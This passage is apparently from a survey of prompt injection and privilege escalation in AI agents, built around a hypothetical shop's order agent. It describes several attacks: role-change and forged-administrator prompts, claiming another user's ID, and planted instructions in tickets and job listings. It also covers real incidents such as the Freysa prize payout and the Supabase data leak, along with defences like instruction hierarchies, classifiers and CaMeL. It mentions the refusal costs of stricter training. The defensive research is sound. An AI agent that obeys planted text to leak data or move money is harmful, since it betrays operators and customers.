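
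A companion benchmark by the same author estimates how often models produce the calls that such a check would need to stop. In its main test, the attack text presents an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%. Individual rates ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 100% for GPT-4o mini.

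These attempts took place in a sandbox, so they are evidence about M but not about P. GLM-4.7 attempted the action in 28.3% of trials when the injection was crudely worded and in all of them when the wording fitted the task. Mellafe Zuvic suggests that businesses are likely to use the cheaper models for high-volume work, but has no data on which models they deploy.

Missing checks are especially serious when a tool accepts broad arguments. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) built TicketOracle, a deliberately vulnerable website with an assistant that answers questions about concerts. The assistant's only tool fetches the contents of a web address. The website also has an administrative service that can list and delete users and that accepts requests only from the machine it runs on.

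The assistant runs on that machine too. An outsider can't contact the administrative service, but can ask the assistant to fetch the service's address, and the request then comes from a permitted machine. The agent needs no password because its authority comes from its position on the network. An operator who listed only the agent's credentials would leave this access out of P. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested seven models in five attack scenarios and report that the models' susceptibility varied substantially.

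### Agents that write database queries

Some agents write their own SQL database queries instead of filling in the arguments of a fixed lookup. This makes them useful for questions the developer didn't foresee, but it also means that P includes anything the database account can do with a query.

An agent can produce the same result as a classic SQL injection with a normal query. The attacker asks for every user's address, the model writes a valid query to retrieve them, and the database runs it like any other query.

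Pedro, Carreira and colleagues studied this risk when such chatbots were new, in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023). They built a job listings website with a chatbot based on LangChain and GPT-3.5. The chatbot's database account could read and change every table. They tested two versions, one that could run a single query per question and one that could run several, and repeated each attack 30 times.

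With LangChain's standard prompt, an attacker did not need a jailbreak. The chatbot deleted a table, changed another user's phone number and listed every user's details whenever the researchers asked it to.

One of the rules added to the prompt prohibited any change to the data, and it stopped a simple request to ignore the instructions and delete a table. A longer attack prompt bypassed the rule in every run by giving the model a new role, claiming special permission and including an invented record in which the deletion had already succeeded.

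Another rule closely resembled the role of the shop's agent. The website inserted the logged-in user's ID into the prompt and told the model to return only that user's data. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query for a record whose ID was both 1 and 2, which returned nothing. But when the same person claimed to be user 2, the model left out the restriction and returned the address. This worked in every run. The website had passed the logged-in user's ID only to the model, which followed the attacker's claim instead.

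Pedro and colleagues also tested attacks by outsiders, who put text in a job listing and waited for another user to ask about jobs. In one attack, the chatbot told that user there were no jobs. This attack succeeded every time on the single-query version and 60% of the time on the other. In a more serious attack, the chatbot replaced another user's email address with the attacker's, which could let the attacker take over the account. The chatbot then answered the original question without mentioning the change.

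The wider comparison covered seven models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. All of them are now obsolete, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 was the most resistant and needed more elaborate prompts, but the researchers reproduced every attack on it except the one that changed an email address.

#### Why a read-only account still leaks

An obvious precaution is to give the agent an account that can read data but not change it. Pedro and colleagues tried this on an online bookshop with a chatbot. The restriction stopped all four attacks that changed the database but neither of the two that read other users' data.

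The permissions Pedro and colleagues used apply to whole tables. A chatbot that looks up one customer's details needs permission to read the table of users, which lets it read every row. In the shop, a read-only account would prevent the query tool from deleting or altering orders, but the attacker could still read the orders of 39,999 other customers. Pedro and colleagues stopped the two remaining attacks with a program that rewrote each query to cover only the current user's rows.

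Limiting the rows may not be enough if the agent can answer questions about totals. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, describe someone who asks for the total tax paid in all regions and then for the total without the northern region. If the north has only one taxpayer, subtracting the second answer from the first reveals what that person paid. The rules may permit both questions, and a system that checks each query separately won't detect the combination. An agent can make this easier because the attacker may only need to state the goal and let the agent work out the queries.

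*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a database agent in which the model that writes the analysis code never processes the data, so instructions planted in the database can't influence it. But the design does not prevent information from leaking through the results and charts.

#### Newer tests

Researchers have seldom tested whether database agents respect individual users' access limits. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that most benchmarks for turning questions into database queries assume unrestricted access. They mark a query correct if it answers the question, even if the user was not allowed to see the answer.

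Wang and colleagues ran a broader security test on six systems that analyse data with SQL and Python. Four were open-source and two were commercial services from Databricks and Google. The researchers identified eight weaknesses, designed 14 attack techniques and wrote 25 attacks for each technique, using the real table and column names of 27 databases. They ran 3,075 tests in total, including tests of one system with three other language models.

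Every system was open to attacks on at least five of the eight weaknesses, and every weakness appeared in at least three systems. One weakness is the shared account with broad access, which Wang and colleagues say many deployments use.

These results show that the problem outlasted the models of 2023, but not how much of it comes from the shared account. All three techniques that exploit the account also exploit another weakness. One relies on the agent trusting false claims about access rights planted in the data, and the other two combine permitted answers in the way described above. Giving every user a separate database identity would probably stop only some of these attacks. DataInterpreter seemed less exposed than the other systems partly because it often failed to connect the task to the database.

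### Documented cases

In the first two cases below, the attacker talked to the agent directly, while in the others, the attacker left text for someone else's agent to read.

#### A shop's order chatbot

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a public report about a chatbot that resembles the shop's agent. Anyone could give the chatbot an order number, and it would look up the order and answer questions about it. Neither the chatbot nor the database checked whether the person asking had placed the order. A user asked for the contact details on other orders and received email addresses and full shipping information, sometimes for several orders at once.

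The order numbers had a fixed prefix followed by six digits, so at most a million were possible, and the chatbot did not limit the number of requests. The attacker was a user who made plain requests, without adopting a persona or claiming authority. If the chatbot's instructions did not forbid such lookups, it stayed within its role. P was too broad, and M already included the attacker's requests.

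#### The Freysa contest

Freysa was a public game that began on 22 November 2024. Participants paid in cryptocurrency to send messages to an agent that guarded a prize pool, and the agent had a tool that could transfer the whole pool to the sender. Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, reports that 195 people sent 482 messages before one of them won. The price of a message had risen to $444.36 by the end. The system prompt and source code were public, so participants could study the rules they were trying to get around.

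The winner was a user of the agent. Willison found what he believes to be the winning conversation in the website's code. In it, the user pretended that the old session had ended and an administrator's session had begun, redefined the tool for approving transfers as a tool for accepting incoming money, and offered a $100 donation. The agent called the tool to accept the donation and so paid out the prize, which was worth $47,316.05 according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*.

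The operator lost the entire pool to one successful message out of 482, because the model's decision was the only thing protecting the money. That success rate, about 0.2%, would look reassuring in a benchmark. The attacker misled the agent about what the tool did, so the agent didn't have to be willing to give the money away. Unlike in a real theft, Freysa's organisers had invited people to try, so the winner was arguably entitled to the prize.

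#### The Supabase demonstration

In 2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack on an agent connected to Supabase, a database hosting service. The connection used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a scenario in which a developer asks Cursor, a programming assistant, to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains an attacker's instructions.

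The attacker was a third party who only needed to submit a ticket. Supabase's row-level security can restrict each account to particular rows of a table, but Cursor was using an account exempt from those restrictions. The agent followed the instructions in the ticket, read private data and wrote it into a text field that the attacker could see.

Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer had reported a leak through MCP, so the attack remains a demonstration. It also objected to the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security, but acknowledged that the agent in this case ran with higher privileges. The two descriptions are compatible because row-level security still applied to ordinary accounts, and the agent was not using one.

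Running the agent under the developer's own identity might not have helped, because a developer may well be allowed to read the whole database. The relevant difference was between the developer's permissions and those of the person who wrote the ticket.

Supabase also offers a read-only mode, which runs queries as a database user who cannot make changes. In the demonstration, this would have stopped the agent from copying the data into the ticket. The agent could still have read the data and might have had another way to send it out. Supabase says that prompt injection remains the main concern even in read-only mode.

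#### Coding agents in public projects

In July 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security described attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These agents can run automatically when someone proposes a change to a software project. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that Meged tested the agents on the three companies' own projects, using default or officially recommended settings.

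The attacker is again a third party. Anybody can propose a change to a public project and write a description of it, but only the project's maintainers and their automated tools have access to its passwords and keys. The agent reads the attacker's description and runs commands from it, which are approved because they look harmless. It then posts the output publicly, where the attacker can read it. Anthropic's agent revealed secrets this way.

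Google's agent failed to enforce a restriction that the operator had configured. Google's security advisory lists the severity as 10.0, the highest possible. OpenAI's agent could read and trust files left by an earlier stage of the work, even if an attacker had influenced that stage.

Meged argues that prompt injection only delivered the attack and that the real weaknesses were in the harness. A command that only reads a file may be safe to approve, and publishing an agent's output as a comment may be a reasonable default, but together they publish the file's contents, including any secrets. An operator therefore can't determine what an agent's permissions allow by examining each one separately.

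The article relies mainly on an interview with Meged, whose company sells automated security testing. Google published an advisory and Anthropic paid him for several reports, which gives his findings some outside support. Anthropic fixed each problem as he reported it, but he says he kept finding new routes. By the last round, he could recover secrets without making the agent contact an outside server or write anything to a file or log.

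## Training and filtering the model to keep its role

Developers can limit what an attacker gets a model to request by training the model to favour the operator's instructions, filtering its inputs and outputs with classifiers, and wording its system prompt more firmly. These measures don't change what the agent's accounts are allowed to do, so an attack that gets through can do as much damage as it could without them.

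### Teaching a model whose instructions come first

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI argued that models often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's system message. They trained a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system message highest and tool output lowest.

A model that ranks instructions still has to do most of what users ask. If the system message makes the model a car salesman, it should agree to speak Spanish but not to sell a car for $1. Wallace and colleagues used other language models to write training examples of both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across different levels of the ranking and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For conflicting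 instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking text, or to refuse if it could not proceed.

They also trained an attacker model to plant instructions in search results, rewarding it for confusing the target model. They then trained the target to give its original answer despite the planted instructions. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting. This rule is simple but too strict for some agents, such as one that has to look up a returns procedure and follow it.

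Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a copy trained without them. Robustness rose by up to 63%. They had deliberately excluded jailbreaks, password theft and injections through tools other than the browser from the examples, but robustness to these attacks also rose, by up to 34%. The model trained on the examples refused harmless messages more often, both questions about its system message and innocent requests worded like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to keep working.

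### Rewards that a program can check

Later methods rely more on reinforcement learning. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 rewrites half of the user prompts so that they conflict with the system prompt. The model being trained is rewarded for working out how the two prompts relate, and it should still carry out the parts of a request that don't conflict with the system prompt.

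Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, criticise this approach because the attack texts are fixed and some tasks are hard in themselves. A model may then fail because it can't do the task, whatever instruction it prefers. Their own version, also from OpenAI, starts from a formal rule. Let Bᵢ₋₁ be the set of responses that the higher-ranking roles allow, and Cᵢ the set that the next role's instructions allow. Then

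Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains any response, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

In the online shop, the system message allows only answers about the logged-in customer's orders. The model should follow a request to answer in French, since it can do so and still discuss only those orders. It should disregard a request for another customer's order because fulfilling it would violate the system message.

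Each IH-Challenge task has a high-ranking instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that checks the response. The instruction might be to include the word "kiwi", reply in a certain format or keep a PIN secret. During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails writes a message for the slot, tests it on the current version of the target, and revises it based on the result. The target trains on the attacker's final message. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder to resist because it tests them on an improving target.

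A model could score well on such tasks by refusing whenever a password comes up. One group of tasks therefore contains harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as failure. When Guo and colleagues removed this group, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score on harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

With all the tasks included, training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its robustness rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's own fixed collection of prompt injections against agents, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public test. The model also became slightly less pleasant to use, with its win rate against the older o1 model in ordinary chats falling from 71% to 66%.

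People who could revise their attacks still sometimes succeeded against the trained model. Guo and colleagues paid 127 remote workers and offered bounties for successful attacks. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained version. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacker model specifically against the finished version, and the attacker's success rate rose.

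The 19 basic types of training task cover words, formats and secrets. None covers the shop's problem, which is whose records a tool may fetch. The improvement on agent injections suggests that the training carries over to other tasks, but an operator can't assume that it carries over to a particular rule.

OpenAI has since trained attackers and defenders together. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces a model that writes training attacks, partly because OpenAI's latest models had already reached top scores on common robustness tests. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), GPT-Red earns a reward for each valid failure it causes. Defenders earn a reward for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so they can't earn it by refusing everything.

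OpenAI also used GPT-Red to attack a working AI vending machine built by Andon Labs. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the machine's agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new $100 item for $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. The cancellation is the same kind of sideways escalation that the shop has to prevent.

A short ranking also leaves out distinctions that matter to an operator. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that current methods derive authority from a few message labels fixed during training. In the shop, a supervisor and a customer would both write as "user", and a carrier's official record and a stranger's delivery note would both arrive as tool output. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, so the model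 has to learn ten pairwise priorities. The levels are the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for each user, the user's message, and data or tool output. They rank instructions but do not identify who placed order 8123.

### Firmer system prompts

Most operators can't retrain a provider's model, but they can add a paragraph to the system prompt that states the ranking of instructions and tells the model to ignore attempts to override it. Wallace and colleagues found that their training worked far better than such a paragraph on GPT-3.5 Turbo, though combining the two did best in some tests. *IHEval* (2025) reports no noticeable improvement from such a paragraph on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large. *Control Illusion* (2025) compares a plain division between system and user messages with versions that repeat the task or add emphasis. None maintained the priority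 consistently, and GPT-4o followed the higher-priority constraint in only 40.8% of responses on average.

A rule about the action itself may work better than a general statement about rank. The safety instructions in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests and the one-hotel rule in Baig and colleagues' trials both reduced forbidden tool calls. Those tests used newer models than the 2025 studies, and different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

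Firmer wording can also make the model turn away legitimate customers. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses prompts that range from a bare "Respect the instruction hierarchy" to explicit rules with a fallback for unclear cases. As the title states, the prompts affect response bias (the model's general readiness to refuse) more than discriminability (its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones). A prompt that mostly raises the readiness to refuse makes the model refuse more ordinary questions as well as more attacks.

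Prompt wording also helps less once a model has been trained to follow the ranking of instructions. Guo and colleagues tested several added defences, including a prompt that restated the ranking and one that repeated the operator's instruction after the user's text. Most of the defences helped the original GPT-5-Mini. On the trained version, the same defences reduced general ability more than they improved robustness, and some made both worse.

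### What classifiers see and miss

A classifier is a separate model or program that labels text, for example as an attack or as harmless. An input classifier reads a user's message or a tool result before the agent's model acts on it. An output classifier reads the model's answer or proposed tool call before the harness sends the answer or runs the call.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes filters on both incoming data and outgoing actions. Many of Anthropic's products use probes to inspect tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction. Some also offer "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both filters.

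An input classifier in the shop might detect a persona prompt or a forged system message. It would probably miss a plain question about the delivery address on order 8123, because the words are the same whether or not the customer placed that order. An output classifier checks the resulting query but has the same problem, unless the harness gives it the facts needed to authorise the call.

A classifier can also misidentify the source of a request, as the reviewing model did in the Codex tests by He and colleagues.

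Output monitoring can help even when the monitor is no stronger than the agent. Guo and colleagues had the trained GPT-5-Mini judge its own responses in a separate call. When they counted flagged attacks as failures, the human attackers' success rate fell from 11.7% to 7.1% of tasks.

Because attacks are rare, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 messages a day, ten of which are attacks. A classifier that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate messages will flag nine attacks and about 100 legitimate messages, so about 92% of its alarms will be false. The shop could raise the threshold for flagging messages to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more attacks.

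Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports that the company has temporarily widened its safety margin against cybersecurity jailbreaks while it works to reduce false positives. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* notes that classifiers on the earlier Opus 5 triggered 85% less often than those on Claude Fable 5, partly because a policy change allowed analysis of source code. A lower trigger rate therefore doesn't prove that a classifier makes fewer mistakes, since the developer may be permitting more.

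### The figures developers publish

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 gives the most detailed recent figures. The table shows results with extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before acting. An adaptive attacker revises its attacks after seeing how a target responds.

| Test | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt | Scenarios with a success | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
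| Coding | Adapted to earlier models on the same scenarios | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Computer use through a graphical interface | Adapted on the test scenarios | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Browser | Attacks by professional red-teamers, in a test Anthropic calls adaptive | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

The safeguards are probes in the first two tests and auto mode in the browser. Without them, Opus 4.8 failed in 31.5% of browser attempts and Mythos 5 in 29.7%, so more capable models aren't always more resistant.

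The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on the zero in the last column, which is the result for the model and its safeguards together. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the system could plausibly fail in about 2.3% of situations and still show no failures in the test. The article also cites OpenAI's admission in December that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

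The same card compares models from several companies on 1,130 fixed attacks from a public competition, selected because they worked on many models. The attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and had a 2.0% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic ran the comparison. It tested its own models without added safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may include added safeguards.

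OpenAI's progress looks smaller in these results than in its own figures. The Hacker News reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had one sixth as many failures as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct injections. On Anthropic's test of indirect injections, the chance that an attack succeeded within 15 attempts was almost the same, 20.0% for Sol and 20.8% for GPT-5.5. Both results can be correct, because a model can get better at resisting hostile users without getting better at resisting malicious instructions in documents.

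OpenAI's newer figures show a similar difference. Its 7 October safety update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), covers prompt injection and jailbreaks in both single messages and longer conversations. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives Sol's robustness as 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones. These percentages are comparable with Anthropic's only if the tests use the same number of attempts and the same kind of attacker.

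In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic reports prompt injection results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every test. It also reports that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

The shop's operator should be careful with all of these numbers. Anthropic's injection tests place the attack in content the agent reads, whereas a dishonest customer types it into the chat. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also found that defences that looked strong on fixed tests often failed against attackers who adapted. Anthropic cites the paper in its own warning about fixed benchmarks.

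### What repetition does to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.2% per attempt, that chance falls to about 18%. Anthropic accordingly described a 1% attack success rate against its browser agent as a meaningful risk, in a test that gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment.

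The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. We can check this against published tests that report both a success rate per attempt and a result after many attempts. The table includes an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, whose results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | At least one success, if independent | At least one success, observed |
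|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini, human attackers | 1.5% | 33 on average | 39% | 36% |
| Trained GPT-5-Mini, human attackers | 0.4% | 52 on average | 19% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success in every row, mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In the computer-use test, the attacker succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15, all in the same scenario. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, so the average rate would not have been a good basis for predicting the results of further attempts in either kind of scenario.

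An operator can't count on having one of the resistant scenarios. If the shop's agent resembles the weak one, a 7.5% success rate per attempt gives an attacker a better than even chance of succeeding within nine attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

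Repeated attempts can also succeed more often than independent ones would, because attackers learn from refusals. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests of 15 commercial models with single messages and with conversations averaging 4.8 messages. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 2.7% of single messages and 24.7% of conversations. Independent attempts would have succeeded in only about 12% of conversations of average length, so the later messages probably built on the earlier ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 3.6% and 16.2%, almost exactly what independent attempts would produce. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different prompts and some Amazon models resisted attacks better in conversations.

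### Rate limits and account bans

A rate limit slows the attacker without changing the chance of success per attempt. If the shop allows five suspicious messages a day from each account, 100 attempts from one account take 20 days. At a 2% chance per attempt, the attacker still has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The delay helps only if the shop uses it to notice the attack and respond.

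A ban can stop the attempts altogether. Suppose the shop detects each failed attempt with probability b and closes the account at once. The chance that the attacker succeeds before the ban is

p / (p + b(1 − p))

With p at 2% and b at 10%, this is about 17%, compared with 87% for 100 unrestricted attempts. An attacker who can open ten accounts raises it to about 84%, so the ban works well only if new accounts are expensive or hard to get, for example if each requires a verified payment card. Automatic bans also make false alarms more harmful. With the classifier in the earlier example, they would close the accounts of about 100 innocent customers a day.

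Neither measure does much against text that a stranger puts in a delivery note. The account that triggers the attack belongs to the victim, and every employee or customer who opens the note gives the stranger another attempt. These attempts are far from independent because the text and usually the model are the same each time, so a note may well work on many people or fail on all of them.

### When the user is allowed to do it

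Some harmful requests don't involve any escalation. A supervisor at the shop who is allowed to read 5,000 customers' orders might ask the agent to work out when a former partner is usually home to receive parcels. The database would permit every lookup because its access rules are based on who is asking and what they want to read, regardless of purpose, but a model that understands the request can refuse it.

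Anthropic tests this kind of refusal separately from prompt injection. It gave Opus 5, working as a coding agent, 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate or dual-use ones, and ran each ten times without extra safeguards. The model refused in 89.00% of the malicious runs and helped in 99.82% of the others. Sonnet 5 refused in 92.37% of the malicious runs but helped in only 91.55% of the others.

In a test of 112 harmful tasks on a computer, Opus 5 refused 93.75%, up from 81.70% for Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement came from requests to compile information on private individuals or produce fraudulent documents, which resemble the supervisor's request. Opus 5.5 seems to be more permissive. Of the models Anthropic compared, it helped the most with legitimate security tasks and refused the fewest malicious requests.

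The supervisor can still invent an innocent reason or ask for delivery times one by one, and the model may not detect the pattern. But refusal stops people who ask openly and makes others work harder. Resistance to injection also helps when the supervisor opens a stranger's delivery note, because no orders leak if the model ignores the instructions in it.

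## Enforcing permissions outside the model

An operator can use ordinary software between the model and its tools to decide whether each tool call runs. Before a call runs, the software checks who influenced it and what those people are allowed to do. It gets this information from login sessions, authorship records and access rules, not from the model's output. A jailbroken model can still request any action, but the software blocks those the attacker isn't allowed to take.

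*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives a short proof that a model can't by itself guarantee that permissions are enforced correctly. Suppose a supervisor who is allowed to approve refunds writes a document asking for one, and a stranger writes another with exactly the same words. A fixed rule that looks only at the text must give the same answer both times, so it either allows an unauthorised refund or refuses an authorised one. The harness could add the author's name to the prompt, but an attacker who controls the model can make it ignore the name.

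Access rules alone can't run an agent, because when a user is allowed to take either of two actions, the rules don't show which one the user wants. An agent therefore needs a model to choose actions and software to limit them.

### Plainer measures

The simplest protection is to run each call under the caller's identity. In the shop, this cuts the number of other customers' orders an attacker can reach from 39,999 to zero. It works only if the receiving system has its own rules for what that identity can do. If a payment service lets any customer refund any order, an attacker can still refund other customers' orders under their own identity.

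Row-level rules enforce permissions inside a database. For example, an operator can require that the customer number on each row of the orders table match the current customer's. The database then adds this condition to every query on the table, including SQL that the model writes, so a query for all orders returns only the current customer's.

Row rules have two common gaps. First, some database accounts are exempt from them, including the one in the Supabase demonstration. Second, many applications use one database account for all customers and keep the current customer's number in a session setting. In a PostgreSQL database, an ordinary query can change such a setting, so a jailbroken model that writes its own SQL could enter another customer's number and read that customer's orders. Giving each user a separate database account closes the second gap.

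Narrow tools limit what the model can do. Instead of accepting arbitrary SQL, the shop's query tool could take an order number and return only the delivery status, while the harness supplies the customer's identity. A jailbroken model then cannot use the tool to retrieve an address. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes designs that prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, and presents this as a trade-off between usefulness and security. The shop's agent, for example, would be unable to answer some reasonable customer questions because no developer had foreseen them.

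Operators can also limit the access tokens that web services issue to programs. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) gives the example of Google Drive, where a token can cover only certain files or only certain operations, such as reading. An agent whose token covers only certain files can't open the rest of the drive, whatever its prompt contains.

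Human approval suits risky actions that fixed rules can't judge, such as a refund for a parcel that may or may not be lost. The approver must have authority that the requester lacks. A dishonest customer who requests a refund will also confirm it if asked, so a member of staff has to decide.

Too many approval requests also tire the people who answer them. In tests by Kim, Choi and Lee, an agent that asked before every tool call would have interrupted its user 4.11 times per task. Willison (2025) warns in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that people facing constant requests may start approving everything. He mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged.

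Identity checks, row-level access rules and narrow tools work well against a hostile customer, but less well against a stranger who puts instructions for the agent in a delivery note. To limit what the stranger can do, the software has to track where the text came from.

### Prompt Flow Integrity

Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), the design by Kim, Choi and Lee, splits an agent in two. A trusted agent reads the user's request and holds a token with all the permissions the user has delegated. An untrusted agent reads outside text and by default has no tools. If a user asks for the date and place of a conference to be emailed to a colleague, PFI works as follows:

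1. The trusted agent runs a web search. PFI stores the result and shows the trusted agent only a label, such as #DATA1.
2. The trusted agent asks the untrusted agent to extract a date and a place from #DATA1.
3. The untrusted agent reads the page and answers. PFI stores the answer under new labels.
4. The trusted agent calls the email tool and puts the labels in the message. PFI replaces them with the stored text just before the email goes out.

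An instruction on the web page can't make the trusted agent call a tool, because the trusted agent never reads it, but the page can still supply a false date or a malicious link. PFI therefore checks whether a label appears in a call that the untrusted agent could not make. If so, it shows the user the text, its source and its destination, and waits for approval. It also asks for approval before outside text appears in the final answer, and before the trusted agent treats that text as instructions, for example when a user wants it to follow an installation guide.

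Kim, Choi and Lee tested PFI with four models from 2024 on extended versions of AgentDojo and of the shell-command tasks in AgentBench, another agent benchmark. Attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent in 39% to 81% of AgentDojo tasks and 95% to 100% of shell tasks, depending on the model. None succeeded against PFI. However, they counted an attack as stopped whenever PFI raised an alert, because the user might refuse the request. The zero success rate therefore assumes that the user refuses every harmful request.

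"Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents" reports no false alarms for its system, PFI, but it counts an alert as correct whenever outside text reaches a privileged action, even if the text is harmless. An alert about emailing someone a news summary would therefore count as correct. PFI raised 1.49 alerts per AgentDojo task, 64% fewer than an agent that asks the user before every tool call.

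In the main comparison, PFI lowered the agent's task completion rate from 81.4% to 61.9% on AgentDojo and from 89.5% to 68.4% on shell tasks. Kim, Choi and Lee examined 108 tasks that failed only under PFI and found that in about three quarters of them, the trusted model had misused the labels or written a poor query for the untrusted agent. PFI also raised the average time per task from 5.5 to 8.9 seconds on AgentDojo and from 3.2 to 9.9 seconds on shell tasks. Token use nearly doubled on AgentDojo and more than tripled on shell tasks.

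### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, sets the plan before the agent reads any outside text. Willison explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. A privileged model receives the request but never the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, uses a second model, called the quarantined model, to find the address, and sends the reminder. The quarantined model has no tools.

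A custom interpreter runs the program and tags each value with where it came from. These tags, called capabilities, can also record who may read the value. If a recipient's address came from an email, an outsider may have chosen it. Before the program sends a message, the interpreter applies a policy, such as sending only to trusted addresses and otherwise asking the user.

The fixed plan and the policies protect against different attacks. The plan ensures that the agent takes only steps that follow from the user's instruction and other trusted information, a guarantee that *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity. Outside text may decide which planned branch runs, but it can't add a step. It can still change the values used in a planned step, and only a policy can stop that.

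Peters-Gill and colleagues examined what happens when several agents, each protected by CaMeL, work together. In one demonstration, a user asked an orchestrator agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained an attacker's instruction. Neither agent's privileged model read this instruction, but the orchestrator put the summary into its message to a notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. The notification agent planned an extra step and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

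Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it reaches the next. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of data values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on tool output, and the receiving agent's privileged model never reads the data values.

They tested both versions on AgentDojo, dividing its tools among two to four specialised agents. Each model faced 949 attacks in each arrangement. The researchers set no policies, so the results measure only the effect of the fixed plan. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

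| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
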